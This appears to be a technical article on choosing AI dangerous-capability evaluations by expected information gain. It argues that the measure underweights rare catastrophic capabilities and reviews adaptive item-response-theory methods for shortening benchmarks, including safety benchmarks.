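# Choosing AI capability evaluations by expected information gain: rare dangerous capabilities and integral probability metrics

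## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the problem of choosing among them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when testers push it to try. The companies that build the most advanced models run these evaluations, and so do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. They want to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could break into a well-defended computer network by itself. Good tests are slow and expensive, and far more abilities are worth testing than anyone has time for, so evaluators need a way to choose which tests to run.

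In Bayesian experimental design, the theory of choosing experiments in advance by how much they should teach, the standard rule is to pick the experiment with the highest expected information gain (EIG). EIG measures how far the result should shift the experimenter's probabilities on average. The formula has no term for the stakes, so it may rank tests for very improbable but catastrophic capabilities near the bottom. This raises the question of whether rules based on a different family of measures, the integral probability metrics, would rank these tests better.

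### What makes a capability dangerous

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Many impressive skills don't meet this definition. Two biology studies suggest that a model can weaken one constraint in a pathway without doing much to the next. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multistage work.

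A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm if the model has it and nobody does anything about it. Its severity is the size of that harm, which is separate from the probability that the model has the ability. The difficulty of choosing tests comes from cases where one is high and the other is low.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer expects severe risk unless it adds new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published policies by the independent evaluation group METR, reports that most companies set such thresholds and compare their test results with them. Developers usually describe the thresholds in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical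 training make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

Someone then has to turn the written threshold into a number. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. It picks a set of tasks that represents the dangerous ability, then maps the threshold to a score on those tasks. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model needs no mitigations, meaning safeguards such as blocking certain requests or restricting who gets access.

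Evaluation results are less clear-cut when a model is near a capability threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking. One way to reach that threshold is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the new controls. The tests had not shown that Astra had the capability, but they left enough doubt for OpenAI to take these disruptive measures.

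### Why nobody runs every test

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers did a poor job of elicitation, which means drawing the ability out. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding (software that lets it use tools and work in many steps), extra computing power while it works, and other aids, because outsiders will probably build such systems around the model later. Refusals can also lower scores. Anthropic ran several of its biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 on a "helpful-only" version, one without the safeguards that make the model decline harmful requests, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

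These evaluations take a lot of computing power and expert time. For one test in the same system card, which asks a model to predict which altered virus shells will assemble properly, each model made eight attempts under each of five conditions, or forty runs in total. Each run had its own high-end graphics chip, up to 24 hours of tool use and an allowance of two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For a second test, on designing RNA sequences, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a human baseline from 57 specialists it has tested since 2018. In a tabletop exercise, five PhD-level biologists were paired with experts in using language models and had 16 hours to work.

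Expert time is probably the hardest of these inputs to scale, and expert judgment still leaves uncertainty. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on LessWrong, agreed that the model probably falls short of the higher weapons threshold, but objected that the finding depends far too much on slow, subjective work by a few people.

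Even an unlimited budget would not produce a complete suite. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding security flaws in software. Flaws differ so much, even within one class, that including them all is impractical, and even coding style can change a model's success rate. Evaluators therefore have to choose a sample for any real suite.

### How evaluators choose tests now

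Gekker and colleagues, of the evaluation company Pattern Labs, recommend starting from the decision that the test should inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system. The official's threat model, the general kind of danger to guard against, is an insider who uses the AI to attack the power plant or similar site where they work. The insider is a software developer with no security training. Some abilities are therefore not critical, since the insider already knows the site and can program. The ability that remains critical is moving from machine to machine inside the network without losing the ability to run malicious code. The last step is to set a threshold, and they suggest that the model must write code that achieves this and causes damage 10% of the time.

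The procedure rules out many candidate tests but gives no rule for splitting a budget among the rest. Gekker and colleagues warn against relying on a single excellent test or on many poor ones, and leave the balance to the decision-maker.

Large developers work in a similar way. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" by tracing the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and asking what minimum set of abilities a model would need for them. When a new version of a model arrives, the company uses inexpensive general benchmarks and light versions of the dangerous-capability tests to help decide whether the model needs a full assessment. The full assessment uses "early warning evaluations", whose alert thresholds are set below the critical level to leave a safety buffer. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too thin, the company may test more often or move the thresholds. It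 also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a coarser kind of triage. OpenAI classes some capabilities, including nuclear and radiological risks and autonomous replication, as "research categories". These could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking, and OpenAI is still developing threat models and advanced tests for them.

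Anthropic publishes a table that matches each biological test to known weapons, new weapons or both. Its reasons for leaving tests out are more revealing, because each is a judgment, made without a formula, about how much Anthropic would learn from a result or how much the result would change. Uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment. It did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. It plans to retire a test on evading DNA-synthesis screening because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory.

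No developer or government institute is publicly known to use EIG, or any other formal information criterion, to decide which dangerous capabilities to test, though internal practice could differ from what companies publish. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and a formula for ranking tests is hard to apply before the tests have been listed.

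In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) present a theoretical model that orders all tests on a single scale by the severity of the danger each can detect. They estimate how dangerous an AI model is by the highest severity at which any test comes out positive. Since tests can miss dangers, this estimate is a lower bound, and it lags behind the truth where tests are sparse or insensitive. Their simulations favour splitting investment between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. This advice is sensible when an AI model reaches milder dangers before worse ones, but less helpful when the candidates are separate capabilities with different odds. The theoretical model also leaves out the harms themselves.

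### Comparing the informational value of tests

Regulators face a legal version of the same problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask what proportionality means in practice. The paper grew out of workshops that the European Commission's AI Office convened.

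They define the informational value of an evaluation as the information it gives about the risk it is meant to assess. A test is more informative if it resembles real conditions, detects meaningful changes in performance, is closely tied to the risk in question and meets the standards of measurement science. Its burden includes the compute, time and staff it requires and its interference with the provider's business. A regulator should demand a test only if no test with a smaller burden is at least as informative, and only if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

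The paper uses three published tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source code as its example. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest. It shows the model the code segments that contain the planted flaws, so failure is good evidence of inability, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the working conditions of security experts and costs more to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws, gives the most statistically reliable results and appears to be the most expensive. None of the three makes the others redundant. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheapest test and running the others only if its results look worrying or inconclusive.

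They argue that comparing tests "cannot rely on a single metric", because one test may be more informative about some aspects of a risk and less informative about others, and its results are themselves uncertain. They call for a coherent set of metrics, with a value judgment to settle what the metrics leave ambiguous. They describe weighing information against burden as an open challenge.

That is a fair objection to anyone who treats an EIG figure as the whole case for a test, but evaluators still need to rank tests. An evaluator who can run only one more test will put one candidate first, whether or not anybody writes down a score. The rule about lighter alternatives also compares tests of the same risk. When one test concerns hacking and another concerns pathogens, the evaluator has to consider how likely and how severe each danger is. Mougan and colleagues list both among the considerations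 but do not say how to combine them.

### From a test result to a probability

A formal rule for choosing evaluations requires the evaluator to express beliefs as probabilities. The prior is the probability the evaluator gives, before the test, to a hypothesis such as that a model has a certain capability. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result if a given hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the result, computed from the prior and the likelihood with Bayes' rule.

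Suppose the prior is 0.2. A model with the capability passes the test 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 10% of the time, perhaps through a shortcut that the testers overlooked. If the model passes, the posterior is

$$P(\text{has it} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

If it fails, the same calculation gives 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. A pass therefore makes a doubtful evaluator fairly confident that the model has the capability, while a failure makes the evaluator almost certain that it doesn't.

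Before the test, the evaluator expects a pass with probability 0.26 and a failure with probability 0.74. Weighted by those probabilities, the two posteriors average to 0.2, the prior. The average posterior equals the prior for every test, so it can't distinguish a good test from a bad one. Tests differ in how far their possible posteriors lie from the prior, and EIG measures that distance. The value of information instead measures how much better the evaluator can act. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines it by comparing a rational agent's expected performance with and without a signal.

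### Two tests and a budget for one

For example, an evaluator might be worried about two capabilities of a new model. Capability O is ordinary, in that it is fairly mild and as likely to be present as not. Capability R is rare and catastrophic.

| | Capability O | Capability R |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the model has it | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Severity if present and unmitigated | 10 | 1,000 |
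| Cost of mitigation | 6 | 20 |
| Expected harm without mitigation | 5 | 10 |

Severity and cost are in the same arbitrary units. The last row is the prior times the severity. Mitigation removes the harm completely, and its cost represents paused work, stricter controls and lost usefulness, like those OpenAI took on with Astra. The two capabilities are independent, so learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. Each has its own test, which is positive exactly when the model has the capability. The two tests cost the same, and the budget covers only one.

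Real tests are never perfect, and a prior of 0.01 for a catastrophic capability would be open to dispute. Assuming perfect tests is still useful because any difference between two selection rules must then come from the rules. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) contains a similar mathematical example, with one even-odds unknown where an error matters little and one improbable unknown where an error matters a lot.

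There is a case for either test. The test for O is equally likely to come back positive or negative, so the evaluator is certain to learn something. The test for R has a 99% chance of coming back negative and confirming what the evaluator already believed. But it has a 1% chance of revealing a danger 100 times as severe as O, so R accounts for twice as much expected harm.

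## Expected information gain

An evaluator using EIG would choose between the tests for O and R by calculating how much uncertainty each test is expected to remove. The standard measure of uncertainty comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to study communication over noisy channels.

### Entropy, KL divergence and EIG

Suppose that an unknown θ, such as whether a model has a certain capability, could take several values, and that p(θ) is the evaluator's probability for each one. The entropy of θ is

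$$H(\theta) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(\theta)}.$$

The logarithm is large for values that the evaluator thinks unlikely, so it measures how surprising each value would be. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely, and 0 if the evaluator already knows the answer.

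The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the posterior after a test result y, compared with the prior, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the result leaves the evaluator's probabilities exactly as they were. Swapping the two distributions usually changes the value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. EIG is the average of this divergence over the results that the test might give, weighted by how likely each result is:

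$$\mathrm{EIG} = \sum_y p(y)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The earlier example of an imperfect test had a prior of 0.2 and an error rate of 10% in each direction. Its results are worth the following amounts, in bits:

| Result | Probability of result | Posterior | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.26 | 0.69 | −0.17 | 0.82 |
| Fail | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
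| Weighted average | | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

For a single result, the fall in entropy and the KL divergence can be very different. If the model passes, an evaluator who was fairly sure it lacked the capability becomes rather unsure, so entropy rises even though the evaluator has learned a lot. The two are equal on average, as the survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) points out.

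EIG equals the expected fall in entropy because the posteriors average to the prior. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the KL divergence splits into two terms. When we average over results, the term with log p(θ | y) becomes minus the expected entropy after the test, and the term with log p(θ) becomes the entropy before the test, since it depends on the posterior only through its average, which is the prior.

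It is also the mutual information between the unknown and the test result, meaning how much either one would reveal about the other. Bayes' rule makes the ratio of posterior to prior equal to p(y | θ)/p(y), so the calculation also works with the unknown and the result swapped:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y) = H(y) - H(y \mid \theta).$$

Here H(θ | y) is the expected entropy of θ after the evaluator sees the result, and H(y | θ) is the expected entropy of the result for someone who already knows θ. In the example, the result has 0.83 bits of entropy before the test. Even for someone who knew θ, it would have 0.47 bits, because the test makes errors. The difference is again 0.36 bits. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, call the two ways of calculating this number its inferential and predictive readings.

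The predictive reading is often easier to use. A test has high EIG if its result is hard to predict because of ignorance about the model, not noise in the test. A coin toss is hard to predict, but its EIG is zero because its result depends only on noise. If a test makes no errors, θ determines the result, so H(y | θ) is zero and EIG equals the entropy of the result. If the result also reveals θ completely, EIG equals the entropy of the prior.

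### Lindley's proposal and Bernardo's derivation

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed expected information gain in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His formula leaves out the stakes because the problem he was addressing had none. *A Quantitative Measure of Experimental Scientific Merit* (2007) also leaves them out for particle physics, on the ground that expected economic payoff is the wrong measure for such an academic field.

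Lindley's proposal did not explain why someone who wants to maximise expected utility should care about entropy. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, gave a reason by treating the experiment as a decision problem. Prangle, Harbisher and Gillespie (2019), in *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations*, set out his steps. The experimenter chooses a design and sees the data but not the true value of θ. The experimenter then reports a probability distribution for θ, which is the only action, and receives a score that depends on the report and the true value. The best design is the one with the highest expected score.

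The result depends on what kind of score one allows. An online exposition that shares Bernardo's title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, gives three conditions. The score must be strictly proper, which means that reporting one's actual beliefs is the only way to get the highest expected score. It must be local, which means that it depends only on the probability that the report gave to the true value, and not on how the report spread the rest. It must also be smooth. Every score that meets these conditions has the form

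$$A \log q(\theta) + B(\theta),$$

where q is the report, A is a positive constant and B is any function of the truth. The expected improvement in score from running the experiment is then A times EIG.

Including severity in the term B(θ) doesn't affect the comparison between tests. An evaluator could set B(θ) to −1,000 whenever the model has capability R, but no report changes B(θ), and its expected value after a test is on average the same as before, so it cancels out. Multiplying the logarithm by severity doesn't work either, because the score is then no longer proper. If the logarithm counts 100 times as much when R is present as when it is absent, someone who believes that R has a probability of 1% would get the highest expected score by reporting about 50%.

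Locality is the most debatable condition, and the exposition describes it as harder to motivate than properness. On a scale of ability, a local score gives no credit for a near miss. If two reports give the true level the same probability, they receive the same score, even if one put most of its probability one level away from the truth and the other put it ten levels away. Locality also doesn't narrow the choice of score for a single yes-or-no question. The probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other, so every score is local, and several besides the logarithm are proper. Locality does narrow the choice for O and R together, because there are four possibilities.

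Bernardo derived EIG because scientists seldom have a clear idea of the utility of their results. That is a good reason to use EIG in much of basic research but a weaker one in the two-test example, where the evaluator has put numbers on severity and the cost of mitigation. An evaluator who must decide whether to restrict a model has to do more than report a belief. DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that measures of information based only on probabilities are less distinct than they may seem from measures that also use utilities. Bernardo's derivation supports him, since it shows that EIG is the right measure for one particular utility function.

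Information can also be measured in other ways. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, observes that statisticians have no universally agreed definition of it, and that any single number captures only the aspect its user cares about most. He requires every valid measure to meet one condition. If someone could take the data from experiment E, add randomness, and produce data just like those of experiment F without knowing θ, then E must score at least as high as F. An error-free test for R must therefore score at least as high as a noisy one. But nobody could produce the R test's result from the O test's result, or the reverse, because the capabilities are independent. The condition therefore doesn't determine how these two tests should be ranked, and EIG's ranking of them comes from the choice of measure.

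The derivation assumes that the evaluator has the right statistical model. Abdulsamad and colleagues limit Bernardo's justification to cases where the data come from the assumed likelihood. Otherwise, EIG may favour experiments that are informative only under the wrong model. For example, an evaluator who overestimates how well a test elicits a capability will also overestimate how much they learn when the test doesn't find it.

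### Gains over successive tests

Information gains add up. The EIG of two tests together is the EIG of the first plus the expected EIG of the second, calculated with the probabilities that the evaluator will hold after the first:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(y_1, y_2) = \mathrm{EIG}(y_1) + \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\big[\mathrm{EIG}(y_2 \mid y_1)\big].$$

By the chain rule, the expected information gain from a series of evaluations is the sum of the gains expected at each step. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster et al., 2023) adds that this sum is correct only if the evaluator updates their beliefs about every unknown in the statistical model after each step, not just the one of interest.

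The EIG of repeating the imperfect test depends on the first result. Assume that errors in the two runs are independent. The first run has an EIG of 0.36 bits. If the model passes, the evaluator is unsure, and a repeat has a higher EIG of 0.46 bits. If the model fails, the evaluator is nearly certain, and a repeat has an EIG of only 0.07 bits. The second run therefore adds 0.17 bits on average, for a total of 0.53. An evaluator who waits for the first result can then decide whether a repeat is worth running.

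### Relabelling the possibilities

EIG depends on the probabilities of the possible values, not on the values themselves. It is the same whether an evaluator describes ability on a scale from 0 to 100, as a school grade or as the logarithm of a success rate, as long as each value on one scale matches exactly one value on the other. Some rival criteria lack this property. Prangle and colleagues show that rewriting the parameters can change which experiments are favoured by a criterion based on Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in θ.

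Statisticians usually count this invariance as a virtue, because the choice of units should not decide which experiment to run. But it also means that an evaluator can't account for the stakes simply by calculating EIG about harm instead of capabilities. In the two-test example, unmitigated harm is 0 if the model has neither capability, 10 if it has only O, 1,000 if it has only R and 1,010 if it has both. Each amount of harm matches exactly one combination of capabilities, so replacing capabilities with harm only relabels the outcomes, and each test's EIG stays the same. The calculation treats 10 and 1,000 as different values but ignores that 1,000 is larger.

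### The choice of target

Merging possibilities changes EIG, unlike relabelling them. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be at any of eight levels of hacking ability, and the capability threshold lies between levels 6 and 7. One test, a benchmark of fairly easy tasks, identifies a model's exact level up to level 4, but every model above that gets full marks. The other test, a hard exercise, shows only whether the model is above the threshold. Neither test makes errors.

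| Target | Easy benchmark | Hard exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The exact level of ability | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Whether the model has crossed the threshold | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits |

If the target is every detail of the model's ability, the benchmark has a much higher expected information gain (EIG) than the hard exercise. But most of that detail concerns levels well below the threshold, and an evaluator who sees the model get full marks still gives even odds that it has crossed. If the target is only whether the model has crossed the threshold, the hard exercise is more than twice as informative. Merging levels of ability into a coarser target can never raise a test's EIG, but it can change which test is best.

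Designers of exams for people have long faced this choice. *A Practitioner's Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2007) contrasts tests that match each question to the current estimate of a candidate's ability with tests that choose questions to distinguish between candidates near the pass mark. It also describes a rule that minimises the expected loss from misclassification, where the test's user sets the losses. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) selects questions for language models using the current ability estimate. That approach suits ranking models, but for a model far below a danger threshold, it would also select questions far below the threshold.

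EIG about a whole model can be arbitrarily larger than EIG about the predictions that matter. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the goal is to predict an unknown function for inputs between 0 and 1, but the function is measured only at distant, widely spaced points. As the measurements become more numerous and more distant, EIG about the whole function grows to infinity, while EIG about the function between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero. The paper also reports a similar problem when an algorithm used whole-model EIG to choose which examples to label from a pool of unlabelled data. Larger pools were more likely to contain obscure examples, and the resulting predictions were less accurate.

 

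*Information-based objective functions for active data selection* gives three ways of specifying what one wants to learn about, each of which leads to a different criterion. The evaluator must therefore judge what matters and choose a target before calculating anything. The thresholds in developers' safety policies offer ready-made targets, but EIG treats a threshold for mild harm the same as one for catastrophe.

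### The two-test example in bits

The tests for O and R each reveal the truth completely, so each has an EIG equal to the entropy of its prior. For O this is 1 bit. For R it is

$$0.01 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.01} + 0.99 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.99} = 0.0664 + 0.0144 \approx 0.081 \text{ bits}.$$

An evaluator using EIG would therefore choose the test for O, which has about 12 times the EIG of the test for R. By the chain rule, it would take thirteen independent tests like the one for R to match one like the test for O. EIG can be calculated exactly here because the results are yes or no. Realistic tests usually require estimates from simulation, which introduce other problems.

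The test for R has a low EIG because the average weights each result's information by its probability. A positive result would provide 6.6 bits, far more than any result of the test for O, but it has a probability of only 1%. A negative result would provide about 0.014 bits. The positive result still accounts for about four-fifths of the test's EIG.

This calculation does not include severity, so the test for R would still be worth 0.081 bits if R were a million times as harmful. It would also be worth 0.081 bits if the prior were 0.99 instead of 0.01, even though the evaluator would then be almost sure of catastrophe rather than safety. No yes-or-no question has more than 1 bit of entropy, so no prior for R could put its test ahead of the test for O. Switching to another proper score may not help. Under the quadratic score, which penalises squared errors in the reported probabilities, the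 test for O is worth 25 times as much as the test for R when each capability is scored separately.

The evaluator could reverse the ranking by making R the only target. The test for O would then have an EIG of zero, because the capabilities are independent. But the evaluator would then be setting by hand the ranking that the formula was supposed to produce, and would be giving O no weight.

### Stakes and probability

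O is 50 times as probable as R, yet EIG favours its test by a factor of only 12. EIG thus credits R with about four times as much per unit of probability. Dividing the entropy of a yes-or-no question by the prior probability p shows the pattern:

| Prior probability p | EIG of an error-free test (bits) | EIG divided by p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 8.1 |
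| 0.001 | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 14.7 |

For small p, the last column is about log₂(1/p) + 1.44, so it rises by about 3.3 each time p falls tenfold. Ranking tests only by the chance of finding a dangerous capability would put the test for R much further behind than EIG does.

EIG underweights rare catastrophic capabilities relative to their expected harm, though not relative to their probability. R accounts for twice as much expected harm as O, but its test gets a twelfth as much credit, so EIG gives O about 25 times as much credit per unit of expected harm.

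The shortfall grows as capabilities become rarer and more severe. Suppose R's probability falls to 0.0001 and its severity rises to 100,000, so its expected harm stays at 10. The test for O now has almost 700 times the EIG of the test for R. As a capability's probability p falls, its severity must rise in proportion to 1/p to keep expected harm constant, but the extra weight EIG gives improbable capabilities rises only with the logarithm of 1/p.

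## Information-based selection of test questions for language models

Researchers already use information criteria to shorten benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare language models. They choose questions within a single test, which is a narrower choice than the one between the tests for O and R, but this is the main use of information-based selection with a track record on real models. The theory behind it comes from exams for people.

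### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory describes a test-taker by one number, the ability θ, and a question by two, the difficulty b and the discrimination a. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

This is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The discrimination, a, sets how steep the curve is at that point. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model three units below it succeeds 5% of the time. If a is 2, those figures become 88% and 0.2%.

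To find a question's difficulty and discrimination, researchers collect answers from many models and fit the curve to them, a step called calibration. They can then estimate a new model's ability from a few calibrated questions and compare models that answered different questions. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives all questions the same discrimination. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found that the Rasch model fitted its data as well as versions with more parameters, probably because the data covered too few models to estimate the extra parameters.

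### How much a question reveals about ability

The Fisher information of a question follows from the curve in three steps. Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log-likelihood of the answer is

$$\ell = y \ln P + (1-y)\ln(1-P).$$

The slope of the logistic curve is aP(1−P), so the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to ability simplifies to

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \left(\frac{y}{P} - \frac{1-y}{1-P}\right) a P(1-P) = a\,(y - P).$$

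Fisher information is the variance of this derivative. Since y has variance P(1−P),

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P) = a^2\left[\tfrac{1}{4} - \left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

The second form shows that information peaks at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. A question that the model solves 10% of the time provides 36% of this maximum, and one that it solves 1% of the time provides about 4%.

Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1, a hundred questions with a 50% success rate give a standard error of 0.2. Matching that with a 1% success rate would take about 2,500 questions.

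An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of ability, uses the formula to find the question with the most Fisher information at that estimate, asks it, updates the estimate and repeats. Strong models therefore get harder questions. If the remaining uncertainty about ability is small, this method is nearly the same as choosing the question with the highest EIG about ability, because the EIG in bits is then about 0.72 times the Fisher information times the variance of θ.

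The low figure for a hard question is an average over correct and wrong answers, as with the test for R. When P is 0.01, a correct answer would shift the estimate about 99 times as much as a wrong one, but correct answers are rare. Here, though, P is the success rate on one question, not the probability that the model has a capability.

### Savings on ordinary benchmarks

Truong and colleagues calibrated 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, using 172 models. They then simulated 200 test-takers and gave each one either random or adaptively chosen questions. The adaptive tests needed 53% fewer questions on average, and up to 86% fewer, to reach the same reliability. The simulated test-takers follow the logistic curve by construction, which makes the method look better. Truong and colleagues also tested a real model left out of the calibration, Llama 3.1 8B, and adaptive questions gave an estimate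 closer to its full-benchmark ability than random ones did.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested six models at 61 to 94 points each during pretraining, the first stage of training, on six benchmarks they had calibrated on 102 other models. To check that a short test measured a real skill, they used it to predict each model's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions, the predictions were off by an average of 20 places when the questions were random and scored by ordinary accuracy, and by 10 when the questions were adaptive. With 500 questions, the average errors were 9.1 places for the random method and 8.3 for the adaptive one.

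A model's answers to a few questions can even predict its performance on unrelated tasks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They gave each new model 16 adaptively chosen questions and predicted its accuracy on 112 tasks it had not seen, with an average error below 7 percentage points. This works because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. A single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in their data. Dividing each question's information by the number of tokens it was expected to use reduced the tokens needed to reach the same accuracy from 141,000 to 22,000.

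*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) estimates a model's average accuracy over a fixed bank of questions. Under idealised assumptions, the best policy draws each question with probability proportional to √(P(1−P)), where P is the model's chance of answering it correctly. This policy draws a question with a 1% chance of success a fifth as often as one with a 50% chance. The full method needs up to five times fewer questions than uniform sampling for a confidence interval of the same width. With enough questions, the interval stays valid even if the statistical model used to select them is wrong.

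### Stopping early

An evaluator can also save money by stopping the test once the result is precise enough. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which uses results from 206 vision-language models, stopping at a margin of ±2.5 points saves 80% of the evaluation cost. The method in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* stops once it has separated each model from its neighbours in the ranking, which takes about 2% of the questions.

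*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once a 97% credible interval for the success rate is less than five percentage points wide. In nine settings, it removed 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials, and scores changed by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Rare successes are a problem for any such rule, because a run of failures soon produces a narrow interval near zero. Pilditch's software therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop if the estimated success rate is below 1%. The nine settings did not test this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, so Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With it, the software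 continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%.

The safeguard is sensible, but in that experiment it applied to any estimated success rate below 10%. Pilditch then chose a default threshold of 1%, and an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it. The software's model of yes-or-no results also limits the success rate on each question to between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it can't represent a question that a language model solves once in a thousand attempts.

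### Safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method to six safety benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model responds safely to harmful requests. One of them, WMDP-Bio, is closer to a capability evaluation, since it tests biology knowledge relevant to weapons and counts correct answers as unsafe.

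In each run they set aside ten models, calibrated the questions on the other models, and used a short test to rank the ten. They compared this ranking with the one from the full benchmark, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order. The table gives the number of adaptive questions that brought the correlation to 0.90, and the correlation from the same number of randomly chosen questions.

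| Benchmark | Questions in full | Adaptive questions needed | Correlation with random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached by 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Random selection did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where about 556 random questions were enough. Calibration for SafetyBench used only 19 models, which may be too few for 11,435 questions.

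The adaptive method favours questions that separate safer models from less safe ones and whose difficulty is close to the model's estimated level. On AIR-Bench, six such questions nearly reproduce the benchmark's ranking of models. But the benchmark covers 314 risk categories, so six questions leave at least 308 untested.

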